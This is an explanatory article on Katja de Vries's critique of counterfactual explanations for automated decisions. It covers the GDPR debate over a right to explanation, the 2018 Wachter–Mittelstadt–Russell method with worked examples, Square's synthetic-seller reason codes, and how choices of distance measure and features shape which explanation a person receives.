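# Katja de Vries on counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

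## Automated decisions, the GDPR and the 2018 proposal for counterfactual explanations

Katja de Vries is a legal scholar at Uppsala University in Sweden who studies how machine learning affects privacy, data protection and discrimination law. According to Uppsala University's staff page *Katja de Vries*, she holds degrees in civil law, cognitive psychology and philosophy, and once worked in a computer science department on a tool that showed users of social networks what others could infer from their data. Her article "Transparent Dreams (Are Made of This)" (*Critical Analysis of Law*, 2021) concerns automated decision-making (ADM), in which an algorithm makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or suspending an account. She asks whether it helps the people affected to learn what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. In the blog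 post *"What if…?"-explanations*, she summarises her answer: such explanations are very promising because they resemble the ones people give each other, but whoever constructs them has to make value choices, which the mathematics can make look neutral. A second article on the subject, "Algodicy", followed in March 2022, according to lawpub.se's *Artiklar av Katja de Vries*.

The usual example is a loan application that is made online, scored by a program and refused by the bank. The applicant may suspect an error in the bank's records, or may want to know whether a pay rise would change the decision. Often the bank cannot or will not tell them. The model may be too complex for anyone to follow, or the bank may treat it as a trade secret or fear that applicants who know the rules will game them. A system whose workings are hidden from the people it affects, for any of these reasons, is called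 a black box.

### What the GDPR grants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and deals with such decisions in two places. One is Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. As the article is worded, none of this applies if a bank employee really weighs the case and uses the score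 as one input among others.

The GDPR also addresses automated decisions in Articles 13 to 15, which concern information. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people when it collects data about them, whether from them or from a third party, and Article 15 lets a person request this information at any time. Under all three, the organisation must disclose the existence of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences of the decision-making for the person.

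None of these articles contains the word "explanation" in connection with a decision. The word appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. The safeguards in that recital include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

People began to dispute whether these provisions create a right to an explanation as soon as the EU had adopted the regulation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would "effectively create" such a right, and journalists and government bodies repeated the claim. The best-known rebuttal was the 2017 paper *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision, and pointed out that only the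 general explanation is possible before a decision. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 can only concern the general workings, because they apply when an organisation collects the data. Article 15 uses the same words, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences". Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, and legislators had removed one from an earlier draft of the regulation. On this reading, the regulation provides only a limited "right to be informed".

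Other lawyers disagreed. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued that the GDPR contains a "right to legibility", and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles found a right to explanation in the phrase "meaningful information". Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that such a right was the remedy people needed. The drafting history is good evidence for the narrow reading, since the legislators considered the stronger wording and dropped it. That reading is weakest for Article 15, because a person can invoke the article after a refusal, and a general description of credit scoring may not be very meaningful to someone who has just been refused. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, nonetheless took the narrow view in its guidelines, some years before the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on "meaningful information" in 2025.

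### An explanation that leaves the box closed

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, both of the Oxford Internet Institute, then turned from what the law required to explanations that organisations could offer even if the law did not require them. They wrote *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) with Chris Russell, who worked in computing at the University of Surrey. The paper, which the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* published in 2018, proposed telling a loan applicant something like this: "The bank refused the loan because your income was £30,000. With an income of £45,000, you would have received it."

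The second half of that statement is a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation gives the values that certain items in a person's data would have needed, with everything else unchanged, for the system to return a different result. Ideally it changes as little as possible, so that it describes what philosophers, following David Lewis, call the closest possible world in which the outcome is different. The explanation describes the system and need not be true of the world. The authors give the example of a woman who trusts a man more because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would trust him less" correctly explains her belief, even if star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

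The authors named three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand the reasons for the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result in future. They found little support for any of these in the GDPR. For understanding, Articles 13 to 15 provide a broad overview, comparable to a privacy notice, rather than the reasons for one person's refusal. People have a binding right to contest a decision, but the regulation does not tie that right to any explanation. Articles 13 to 15 refer only to the first and fourth paragraphs of Article 22, while the right to contest is in the third, so on the authors' reading a company need not tell people that they have it. People can also have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16, but the company need not say which records mattered, and someone with a large file might have to check tens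 of thousands of entries. The GDPR does not directly address advice on how to get a better result next time.

The proposal therefore went further than the law, at least as its authors read it. Under the proposal, organisations should give counterfactual explanations "unconditionally" to anyone who asks, regardless of whether the decision was favourable, involved a human or had significant effects.

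Wachter and colleagues argued that none of the three aims depends on seeing inside the model. Large neural networks of the time had more than ten million adjustable parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items, so a full account of the inside might be useless to a layperson even if an engineer could produce one. The main alternative was to build a simple model that approximates the complex one around a single case. Wachter and colleagues compared this to telling a driver who wants to go north simply to head north, which works for a short trip but is bad advice for a long one because the road may double back. A simplified model can likewise give opposite explanations depending on how wide a range of cases it covers. A counterfactual avoids that problem because it identifies a specific point at which the real model gives a different answer. It also discloses nobody else's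 data and very little of the model, provided the organisation limits how many counterfactuals it gives out.

A counterfactual explanation is most useful to an applicant who suspects an error. Someone who earns £50,000 and learns that they were rejected because their income was recorded as £30,000 has all the information they need to complain. It is less useful to someone who thinks that income should not count in this way, or that the bank treats a whole group unfairly. The authors conceded that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias, and that they may not be enough when it matters how the system works.

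### The calculation

To train a neural network, engineers hold the examples fixed and adjust the network's internal weights until its errors are small. The method for finding a counterfactual reverses this. The weights stay fixed and a computer adjusts the person's data, looking for the hypothetical data that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, a list of numbers such as income, age and years at the current address, and x′ is a hypothetical version of that list with some values changed. The model is f, so f(x′) is the score it would give the hypothetical person, and y′ is the score the real person wants. The first term is the squared difference between these two scores, so it is zero when the hypothetical person gets the desired score. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance function, which measures how far the hypothetical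 case is from the real one.

The two terms conflict, because reaching the target requires changing the data, and any change adds distance. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily missing the target counts. Suppose a bank's score rises by 0.1 for every extra £1,000 of income and reaches the required value at £45,000, that the applicant earns £30,000, and that each £10,000 of change counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 1, the sum is smallest at an income of £40,000, which would still mean a refusal. With λ at 10 the answer moves to £44,500, and with λ at 100 to £44,950. The method therefore solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. The search starts from several random points, because it can get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The best result is kept, and the others can serve as additional explanations.

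Everything now depends on d. The authors suggest taking the difference between x and x′ for each feature, ignoring its sign, dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The index k runs over the features. To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) of income, one finds the median income in the data set, measures how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Half of the people in the data set have incomes within one MAD of the median.

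The division makes differences in separate features comparable. A change of 1 is trivial for annual income in pounds but large for years of schooling. After the division, a feature that varies a lot from person to person can change a lot in the counterfactual without adding much to the distance. The standard deviation would serve a similar purpose, but a few extreme cases can distort it, whereas they hardly affect a median.

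Using plain differences instead of squared ones has a separate purpose, which is to keep the explanation short enough to read. With squares, moving one feature by two units counts as 4 and moving two features by one unit each counts as only 2, so the search tends to make small changes to every feature. With plain differences both count as 2, and the search tends to change only one or two features.

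### Five law students

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested several distance functions on data about American law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict a student's first-year average from grade-point average (GPA) before law school, entrance exam score, and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. They chose the data because models trained on it are known to show bias against Black students. Predicted scores are scaled so that 0 is average, and for each student they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly 0. For the two students with above-average predictions, this meant asking what would lower the predicted score to average.

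At first, the search treated race as an ordinary number. With plain squared differences, it produced values for race of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, which are meaningless. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept whichever result was closer to the real student. The table gives these corrected results as GPA, exam score and race.

| Student's predicted score | Actual data | Squared differences | Squared differences, rescaled for spread | Absolute differences divided by MAD |
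|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, Black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, Black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

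Measuring distance by squared differences without rescaling produces absurd advice. GPAs span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of several grade points counts as a small distance, and the last student would need a GPA of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. Rescaling brings the grades back to plausible values. With the authors' preferred function, the GPA does not change at all, and the same student needs only an exam score of 34.9. All three results are for the same student and model, with only the measure of distance changed.

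Under all three functions, the counterfactuals change both Black students' race to white and leave the white students' race unchanged. For example, the third student would have had an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. This fits the actual data, in which that student has better grades and a better exam score than the last student but a lower prediction. Such a counterfactual shows that the model's treatment of the person depends on race, which may give them grounds to contest the decision, though it is no use as advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn against concluding that a model ignores race because an explanation doesn't mention it, since the three white students' explanations never mention race and come from the same model.

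The method also treats features as independent of one another, as if income could rise while the job stayed the same. The authors defend this assumption for people who are checking their records, since a typing error in one field does not alter the others. It is less reliable as a guide to future behaviour, and they acknowledge that a new career taken up for the higher salary may change other features the model uses. The model may also change before the person reapplies. As one remedy, they suggest that the bank could promise by contract to give the loan to anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period.

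They called their distance function "a sensible first choice", to be refined for each subject and task. They left it to later research to decide which measures suit which sectors and how many of the possible counterfactuals a person should receive. People adopted counterfactuals without waiting for that research. Sokol and Flach, in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, described them as "becoming a de facto standard" for explaining algorithmic decisions. They said counterfactuals were popular mainly because lay people could understand them and because they complied with the GDPR's "right to explanation". Two of the three people behind the proposal had argued that this right does not exist.

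## Why de Vries favours "What if…?" explanations, 2020 to 2021

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended counterfactual explanations largely on practical grounds. De Vries started from a doubt about transparency, the ideal these explanations are meant to serve. In *How to open an algorithmic black box* (2021), the abstract of a seminar at Queen Mary University of London, she writes that it is "problematic on many levels" to assume, as people often do, that they can hold an automated system to account once they can see how it works.

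### What transparency does not provide

One difficulty is deciding what to reveal. A bank could publish the source code of its scoring program, or the records used to train it. Most applicants could not follow either, and neither would tell them much about why they were refused. The bank could publish a plain summary instead, but de Vries points out that such summaries easily become too general to explain any particular decision.

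People can also see something, such as the weights of a large neural network, without understanding it. The third problem de Vries raises is power. She writes that transparency is "an empty shell" if existing power structures prevent people from acting on what they learn. A loan applicant, for instance, may understand exactly why the bank refused the loan and still be unable to do anything about it. In the seminar abstract, she adds that opening a black box remains an empty gesture if nobody questions whether the automated system is needed at all. For example, a full account of how a program selects benefit claimants for fraud checks does not settle whether a program should be doing this.

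She also warns that transparency tools can do harm, because they can make a system seem more reliable than it is. In 2020 she cited work by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, who studied data scientists using software meant to show how a model reaches its predictions. The data scientists trusted the software too much, and few could correctly describe what its charts showed. They were professionals inspecting models, so this is only indirect evidence about people refused a loan. But an applicant is even less likely than a data scientist to notice that an explanation is misleading. The warning also applies to counterfactual explanations, since they are transparency tools.

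De Vries's 2021 article appeared in a special issue on digital transparency edited by Ida Koivisto, a scholar of public law at the University of Helsinki. The contributors presented their papers at an online conference on 7 May 2021. The University of Toronto's announcement of the conference, *Transparency in the Digital Environment*, raises the possibility that humans could not understand government by algorithm even if they could see it. In *The Digital Rear Window*, Koivisto argues that transparency never gives a clear view of power, because people can see an abstraction such as governance only once someone represents it in documents or statistics, and whoever does so chooses what to include and what to leave out.

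Koivisto concludes that the link between transparency and truth may be breaking, and she worries about what this means for democracy. De Vries also thinks that people construct the realities they claim to reveal, but she draws a more hopeful conclusion. If people construct every account of a system, an account of an invented case may be as good as any other, provided it helps the person who receives it.

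### From the factual to the counterfactual

In the seminar abstract, de Vries proposes asking "What would happen if…?" and "How could it work differently?" about a black box, instead of the usual "How is this really working?" She admits in the blog post that this is an odd way to pursue transparency, which people associate with uncovering a hidden truth. Counterfactuals seem to belong with speculation about what would have happened if someone had shot Hitler in 1944, yet people use them all the time to explain things to each other.

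De Vries takes her example from her own teaching. Students sometimes challenge the grades she gives, but none has ever asked for a scan of her brain or a record of the other exams she has marked. Both might reveal something about how she decided the grade. She finds that students often want to know how they could have done better.

A good answer to that question avoids much of the trouble with transparency. The teacher only has to describe a better exam, so she does not have to decide which of her mental processes to disclose. The student can understand the answer, because it is about work they have just done, and can use it next time. De Vries thinks someone refused a loan likewise needs an explanation of that one decision, with some reasonable steps towards a better outcome.

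The comparison works best for students who accept the teacher's standards and want to meet them. A student who suspects the teacher of marking women more harshly needs to see other students' exams and grades, which nobody has asked de Vries for. An applicant who suspects a bank of discrimination is in the same position, as Wachter and colleagues had conceded. Students can also argue with their teacher, who can change the grade, but an applicant who receives a counterfactual from a program has nobody to argue with unless the bank provides someone, as Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes requires.

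The 2018 method addresses only one of de Vries's two counterfactual questions, "What would happen if…?" It cannot show an applicant how the bank might assess people differently, so it leaves "How could it work differently?" unanswered. De Vries connects empowerment with the ability to imagine "parallel histories and realities", which seems to require answers to both questions.

### Judging a fabrication

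De Vries had begun to develop these ideas in "You never fake alone", a 2020 article about what she calls creative AI, meaning models that produce new data resembling their training data, such as photographs of people who do not exist. Public debate about these models was mostly about deception, including political deepfakes, identity scams and bullying. De Vries shared some of that concern, but thought it relied on too sharp a division between fact and fabrication. People have to construct real data too, and may do it badly. If a collection of real photographs contains too many white men, adding invented faces of other people can make it more representative of the population.

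She therefore proposed accepting that synthetic data are fabricated and asking "whether it is fabricated well". The answer depends partly on statistical measures, such as how closely the data resemble the real data, and partly on the professional standards of the field that uses them. It also depends on the purpose, since a synthetic text that reports a political event has to meet higher standards than one that describes sneakers in an online shop. Although a president's tweet and a piece of investigative journalism are both constructed, de Vries did not consider them equal, because people made them with very different care.

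In the article, de Vries also considers whom a fabrication helps. She borrowed a scheme from Algirdas Greimas, a theorist of narrative, who sorted the participants in a story into roles such as subject, helper and opponent. She applied it to an airport security officer who watches camera footage on which a program circles possible threats in red. One could see the officer as in charge and the program as the helper, or see the program as driving the work and the officer as assisting it. A generator of synthetic data can likewise be an opponent when it produces a deepfake that deceives people, or a helper when it produces an example that explains a decision. One could ask the same about a counterfactual explanation, which might help an applicant improve their position or help a bank make a refusal look reasonable.

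In the same article she argued that transparency only has "real bite" if it gives people knowledge they can act on, and that explaining individual decisions, for example through counterfactuals, contributes to this. She also suggested a use for synthetic data that comes closer to the question "How could it work differently?" Engineers could train a system on invented data that show the world as people think it should be, much as parents read their children stories about female pirates and black doctors. The system might then treat people differently, whereas a counterfactual explanation only tells them how the existing system treats them.

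### Synthetic sellers at Square

De Vries's example is a fraud-detection system from Square, an American company that processes payments for businesses. Its machine-learning model may suspend a seller whose activity looks suspicious. The sellers were Square's, though her 2020 article describes them as eBay's. She relies on *Making AI Interpretable with Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Juan Hernandez and a co-author identified only by the username @damienrj. They ask what a suspended seller would have had to look like for the model to clear them.

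Hernandez and @damienrj rejected the simplest method, which is to alter the seller's data at random until the model gives a different answer, because many of the signals in the data are correlated. A random change might, for example, double a seller's number of sales while halving their revenue, which would describe a business that is unlikely to exist. Tiny changes can also alter a model's answer without meaning anything. In a well-known demonstration, which they reproduce, a model recognises a photograph of a panda but classifies it as a gibbon after someone adds faint noise to the pixels. The noisy picture is very close to the original, and people still see a panda in it, so the different result explains nothing about either animal.

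They wanted hypothetical sellers who could plausibly exist, and used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce them. A GAN has two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into invented records and a discriminator that learns to distinguish these from real ones. Engineers train the two against each other, so the generator produces more realistic records as the discriminator gets better at spotting invented ones.

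After training, the generator produces many synthetic sellers, which the company can store in advance. The fraud model scores them, and those below the threshold for suspicion count as cleared. When the model suspends a real seller, a program finds the K most similar cleared synthetic sellers, where K is a number the engineers choose. It averages their values for each signal, so that oddities in any one seller matter less, and compares the suspended seller with the average. The signals that differ most become the "reason codes" for the decision.

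To measure how similar two sellers are, the program uses cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σaₖ² × √Σbₖ²)

Here a and b are the two sellers' lists of signals, after the engineers have put the signals on a common scale, and k indexes the signals. The result is 1 if both lists have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites. Overall size makes no difference, so a seller with the values 4 and 2 counts as a perfect match for a cleared seller with the values 2 and 1, whose signals are half as strong. The distance function that Wachter and colleagues preferred would place these two sellers some way apart.

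Suppose the common scale counts standard deviations above the average seller, and a suspended seller scores 4 for daily transactions, 1 for sales at night and 1 for refunds. If the similar cleared sellers average 1.5, 0.8 and 1, the differences are 2.5, 0.2 and 0, so the program gives the number of transactions as the main reason. Comparing the seller with similar sellers rather than all sellers makes the reasons more specific. For example, taking most payments after midnight would be odd for the average business but normal for a bar.

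Hernandez and @damienrj tested whether the synthetic sellers were realistic, mainly by comparing correlation matrices, which show how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. Before training, the matrix for the synthetic sellers was essentially random. After 1,000 training rounds it had more and stronger correlations than the real matrix, and by about 2,000 rounds it closely resembled the real one and had stopped changing much. Individual signals also stayed within reasonable ranges, although their distributions were smoother than the real ones and had more outliers. An early version of the generator had produced only a narrow range of sellers. The engineers reduced this problem by training with a measure of how far the synthetic data as a whole were from the real data, instead of judging each record real or fake.

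This is good evidence that the synthetic sellers resembled Square's customers as a group, but weaker evidence about any single synthetic seller, because a matrix of pairs can look right even if some records combine three or four signals in an impossible way. De Vries wrote in 2020 that statistical resemblance is a good indicator of whether synthetic data are representative, but "no more than an educated guess".

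There is less evidence for the reasons themselves. Hernandez and @damienrj reviewed sellers whom the model suspected of fraud and found the reason codes intuitive. For one high-risk seller, the main signals concerned transactions and links to "known bad actors". But the seller might differ most from the cleared ones in a signal that the fraud model largely ignores. Hernandez and @damienrj also do not report running the averaged values through the model to check that it would clear a seller who had them. A suspended seller would therefore learn what makes them stand out, but not for certain which change would have prevented the suspension. In her blog post, de Vries describes a simpler version, in which the seller sees the nearest hypothetical seller whom the system would not have banned. This is closer to the 2018 proposal than to Square's averaging.

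Hernandez and @damienrj wrote that the codes "could be used" to explain a decision to a seller, but they reported no trial in which sellers received them. Their work therefore does not show whether sellers would have understood the codes or recovered their accounts more often. If the reason given were a link to known bad actors, an honest seller who had unknowingly dealt with a fraudster could not undo the link, and a dishonest one would learn which contacts to hide. By the standard de Vries set in 2020, Square had tested the statistical quality of its synthetic sellers but not their usefulness to the people it suspended.

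## Why de Vries says counterfactual explanations are not neutral, 2021 to 2022

Square's engineers had to decide how to measure the similarity of two sellers and how many cleared sellers to average. Someone has to make choices like these for every counterfactual explanation, and de Vries thinks the mathematics makes them easy to overlook. In her blog post she attributes the popularity of the 2018 method partly to the way it turns an explanation into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. This reminds her of the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's phrase "Calculemus!" ("Let us calculate!"). Leibniz hoped for a language of symbols so exact that philosophers who disagreed could sit down like accountants and work out who was right. De Vries calls this the "happy belief" that calculation can solve any problem.

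Accountants can settle a dispute this way because they already agree on the figures and the rules. The 2018 formula also gives a definite answer, but only after someone decides which features may change and how to scale them. Two companies could calculate correctly and still give the same person different explanations. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) note in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that the algorithms now in use do produce different explanations.

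### Several true explanations of one ban

De Vries imagines an online marketplace that bans a seller as a suspected fraudster. Ideally the seller would get one simple explanation, such as that the system would have cleared an otherwise identical seller with 10,000 fewer transactions a day. She thinks real decisions are rarely so simple, because they combine many related reasons. The system might also have cleared someone who worked 40% less at night, had one more star in their reviews, banked in the EU or used a different profile picture. Or it might have cleared someone with 350 fewer transactions, a different gender and an EU bank account.

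In her seminar abstract, de Vries writes that counterfactuals "all tell convincing yet different stories" about a decision. She calls this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a samurai's death. The comparison is imperfect because the witnesses cannot all be right, while the seller's counterfactuals can all be true, since each describes how the system would treat a different hypothetical seller. De Vries adds that counterfactuals can contradict each other, but this can only apply to the advice people draw from them. For example, the seller cannot follow both a counterfactual with fewer transactions and one with more transactions and much better reviews.

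An invented example shows how several explanations arise from one simple rule. Suppose a marketplace bans any seller for whom

T/100 − 4R > −6

where T is the number of daily transactions and R is the average rating out of five stars. A seller with 1,000 transactions and 3.5 stars scores 10 − 14 = −4, so the marketplace bans them. With 800 transactions the score would be 8 − 14 = −6, which is no longer above the limit. With 4.0 stars it would be 10 − 16, which is also −6. The marketplace could truthfully tell the seller that 200 fewer transactions would have prevented the ban, or that half a star more would have. A hundred fewer transactions together with a quarter of a star more would have been enough too.

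De Vries discusses a textbook chapter on counterfactual explanations by Dandl and Molnar. In their example, a person would not have burned their tongue if they had not sipped hot coffee. Other counterfactuals also hold, such as waiting five minutes or adding cold milk. Dandl and Molnar call this the issue of "multiple truths" and say it can be handled by either reporting all the counterfactuals or choosing the best one by some criterion. De Vries finds both approaches problematic.

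Reporting every counterfactual can overwhelm the person. If a model uses ten signals that a seller could change, there are 175 combinations of up to three signals, even before considering how far each should move. Full reporting can also disclose too much of the model. In the invented example, two counterfactuals are enough to reveal the whole rule. A seller or a fraudster who knows that the limit is a straight line can draw it through 800 transactions at 3.5 stars and 1,000 transactions at 4.0 stars, and find that 1,200 transactions are safe at 4.5 stars. A complex model would take many more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but each one discloses a little more of it.

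Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They advised organisations to consider giving several diverse counterfactuals, because the nearest one may depend on accurate data that the person cannot change, even when changing something else would also improve the result. Giving several helps a seller who cannot influence reviews but could accept fewer orders, and it makes it harder to mistake one explanation for the only one.

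But someone still has to decide how many counterfactuals to give and how different they must be. Wachter and colleagues suggested using the solutions that their search finds from different starting points, which works only if those searches can reach different solutions. Under the invented rule, the sum that the program minimises has a single lowest point, so every search would end at the same answer, and the seller would receive one explanation although others exist. To find the others, engineers would have to define "different" and instruct the program to look for them.

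According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, many existing methods return a single counterfactual, some return a diverse set, and others rank the candidates or let the user choose. Letting the user choose seems closest to the empowerment de Vries has in mind, because sellers know better than the marketplace which changes they could manage. But the marketplace still decides which options to offer, and has a reason to offer few if it wants to keep the model secret.

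### Characteristics a person cannot change

A marketplace that has to select counterfactuals could start by dropping those that nobody can act on. De Vries asks whether it should therefore leave out gender and ethnicity, which a seller cannot easily change, or whether that would hide discrimination.

Suppose the marketplace in the invented example adds 2 to every woman's score. A woman with 800 transactions and 3.5 stars then scores 8 − 14 + 2 = −4, and the marketplace bans her. A man with the same record scores −6 and keeps trading. If the marketplace leaves gender out of its explanations, it will tell her that 200 fewer transactions or half a star more would have prevented the ban. This is true, but the marketplace gave the first seller the same explanation under a rule that ignored gender, so neither seller could tell from the explanation which rule applied.

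Telling her that the system would have cleared a man is useless as advice, but it may be her best ground for contesting the ban. The same is true of the change of race in the law students' counterfactuals. Dropping every feature that a person cannot change would remove that evidence in both cases.

A company can avoid this conflict by answering separately what the person could change and whether someone of another gender would have received the same decision. Wachter and colleagues discuss work by Matt Kusner and colleagues that uses the second question as a test of fairness, under which a decision is fair only if it stays the same when the person's race or sex is different. This test is hard to apply because a program that changes only the entry for gender will miss discrimination that works through a profile picture or a first name.

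Other methods build the restriction into the search. Engineers program it to keep place of birth fixed, let age only increase and keep everything else within plausible limits. Wachter and colleagues used a limited version of this in a second experiment, on a database used to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage. Their network calculated a risk score from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they kept every value within the range found in the training data. One explanation was that a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her plasma glucose concentration were 158.3 and her insulin level two hours into a test were 160.5.

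Limits of this kind prevent absurdities such as a grade-point average of 8.4, but they do not ensure that the person can make the change. A suggested insulin level may occur in real patients, but nobody can simply decide to have it. The same counterfactual, such as raising an average review score from 3.5 to 4.0 stars, can also be easy for one person and very hard for another. A seller with ten reviews needs five more five-star reviews to reach 4.0, while a seller with 1,000 reviews needs 500.

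A feasible change may also be the wrong one to recommend. In a doctoral thesis made up of several papers, Timo Freiesleben and co-authors argue that recommendations should help people become better qualified, not just game the prediction. A loan applicant who pays off debts becomes a safer borrower, but a dishonest seller who splits 1,000 transactions between two accounts is as dishonest as before. A filter for feasibility would allow both changes. The distinction is less helpful to an honest seller banned by mistake, who has nothing to improve.

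### What counts as nearest

After a company decides which features may change, it still has to decide which of the remaining counterfactuals is nearest. De Vries asks whether a hypothetical seller who differs only in gender is nearer to the real one than a seller with an extra year of high school. She also asks whether a bank account in another place is a smaller change than one more star in the reviews. The company cannot measure which change is smaller, because the features have no common unit.

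The 2018 distance function measures each change in units of the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of people in the data set from the median. The table applies this to the first invented seller, with a MAD of either 400 or 100 for daily transactions and 0.5 stars for ratings in both cases.

| Change that would have prevented the ban | Distance if the MAD of transactions is 400 | Distance if the MAD of transactions is 100 |
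|---|---|---|
| 200 fewer transactions | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Half a star more | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 fewer transactions and a quarter of a star more | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With a MAD of 400, the seller learns that they had too many transactions, but with a MAD of 100, they learn that their rating was too low. The seller and the rule are the same in both cases, and only the comparison group differs. The marketplace might get 400 from all its sellers, who range from hobbyists to wholesalers, and 100 from those who sell the same kind of goods, and it could defend using either group.

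The nearest counterfactual depends on the formula as well as the group. If engineers squared the scaled differences before adding them, then with a MAD of 400 the nearest counterfactual would be a seller with 160 fewer transactions and a rating a tenth of a star higher, a combination that is not in the table.

The MAD usually doesn't work for gender. Suppose the marketplace records men as 0 and women as 1, and 70% of its sellers are men. The median is then 0, and because most sellers are at a distance of 0 from it, the MAD is also 0. The formula would require dividing by zero, so someone has to enter a number by hand. If they count a change of gender as 1 simply because it is convenient, it becomes as large a step as half a star.

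For this part of her argument, de Vries relies on Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), they compared counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American law has long required lenders to give rejected applicants. Both kinds of explanation single out a few features and leave out the rest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued that the usefulness of these explanations depends on four easily overlooked assumptions.

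The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, which is not true of the insulin level. The second is that the distribution of the training data is enough to make features comparable. The MAD relies on this assumption, but the spread of ratings among sellers does not show how hard it is for a seller to raise their rating. The third is that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. A seller who gives up 200 transactions a day also gives up income, and may then look worse to a bank.

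The fourth assumption is that the model is stable over time, has only two possible outcomes and is monotonic, meaning that increasing something that counts in a person's favour never starts to count against them. A marketplace's model is not monotonic if it treats near-perfect ratings as a sign of fake reviews. A banned seller who follows the advice to raise their ratings may then raise them too far and be banned again.

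Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also pointed out a difficulty with tailoring explanations to the person. A company that guesses what someone can change is making decisions about that person's life, but to avoid guessing it has to collect more information about that life. They also noted that whoever selects the features has a great deal of unchecked power. For instance, a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale might prefer to tell sellers to improve their ratings.

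Little of this contradicts the 2018 paper. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that philosophers had long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They wrote that the choice of counterfactuals might have to take account of a person's capabilities, the sensitivity of the data, and ethical or legal requirements. They defended using counterfactuals to find errors in records. Adding up absolute differences makes sense for this use if errors are independent and mostly small, because the smallest total then points to the most likely combination of errors. Even then, the MAD is only a proxy for how often clerks mistype data, because it measures how much people differ from one another. For advice, the nearest counterfactual should be the one that takes the least effort, which is a different quantity from the sum of these differences.

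Wachter and colleagues left such questions to later research, whereas de Vries treats them as choices about values. Although research can establish how often ratings are wrong or how long it takes to improve them, it cannot settle whether an explanation should mainly help people comply with a system or help them challenge it.

De Vries objects to presenting counterfactual explanations under a "cloak of neutrality and objectivity", but does not conclude that companies should stop giving them. She compares constructing one to walking through a garden of forking paths, and sees no problem in having to make normative decisions along the way. Her blog post does not specify what companies should disclose. A company could at least state which features it excluded, which group it used for comparison and whether it found other counterfactuals. A banned seller may find a note about scaling no more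 useful than source code, for the reasons de Vries gives, but a seller who knows that other explanations exist can ask for them.

### Empowerment and the right to contest

In the subtitle of *Algodicy* (2022), her second article on the subject, de Vries asks whether counterfactual explanations can be used to empower the individuals subject to automated decision-making (ADM). Colonna and Greenstein published the article in *Law in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with papers from a Nordic conference held in Stockholm in November 2020, so it may be older than its date suggests. The subtitle also includes the phrase "Justifying Algorithmic Suffering", and the title appears to play on "theodicy", a word Leibniz coined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* defines a theodicy as an attempt to show how God's justice and goodness can be upheld despite the evils in the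 world. A theodicy may reconcile people to their suffering without ending it, and one could suspect that an explanation of an automated decision does the same.

One test of empowerment is whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision, a right the GDPR sometimes gives them. De Vries does not discuss that right in her blog post, but the problems she describes affect it. A counterfactual shows that a different result was possible, which is not evidence that the decision was wrong. Any system that bans some sellers and clears others will have a counterfactual for everyone it bans. A real fraudster with 1,000 transactions and 3.5 stars would receive the same explanation as an honest seller with those figures.

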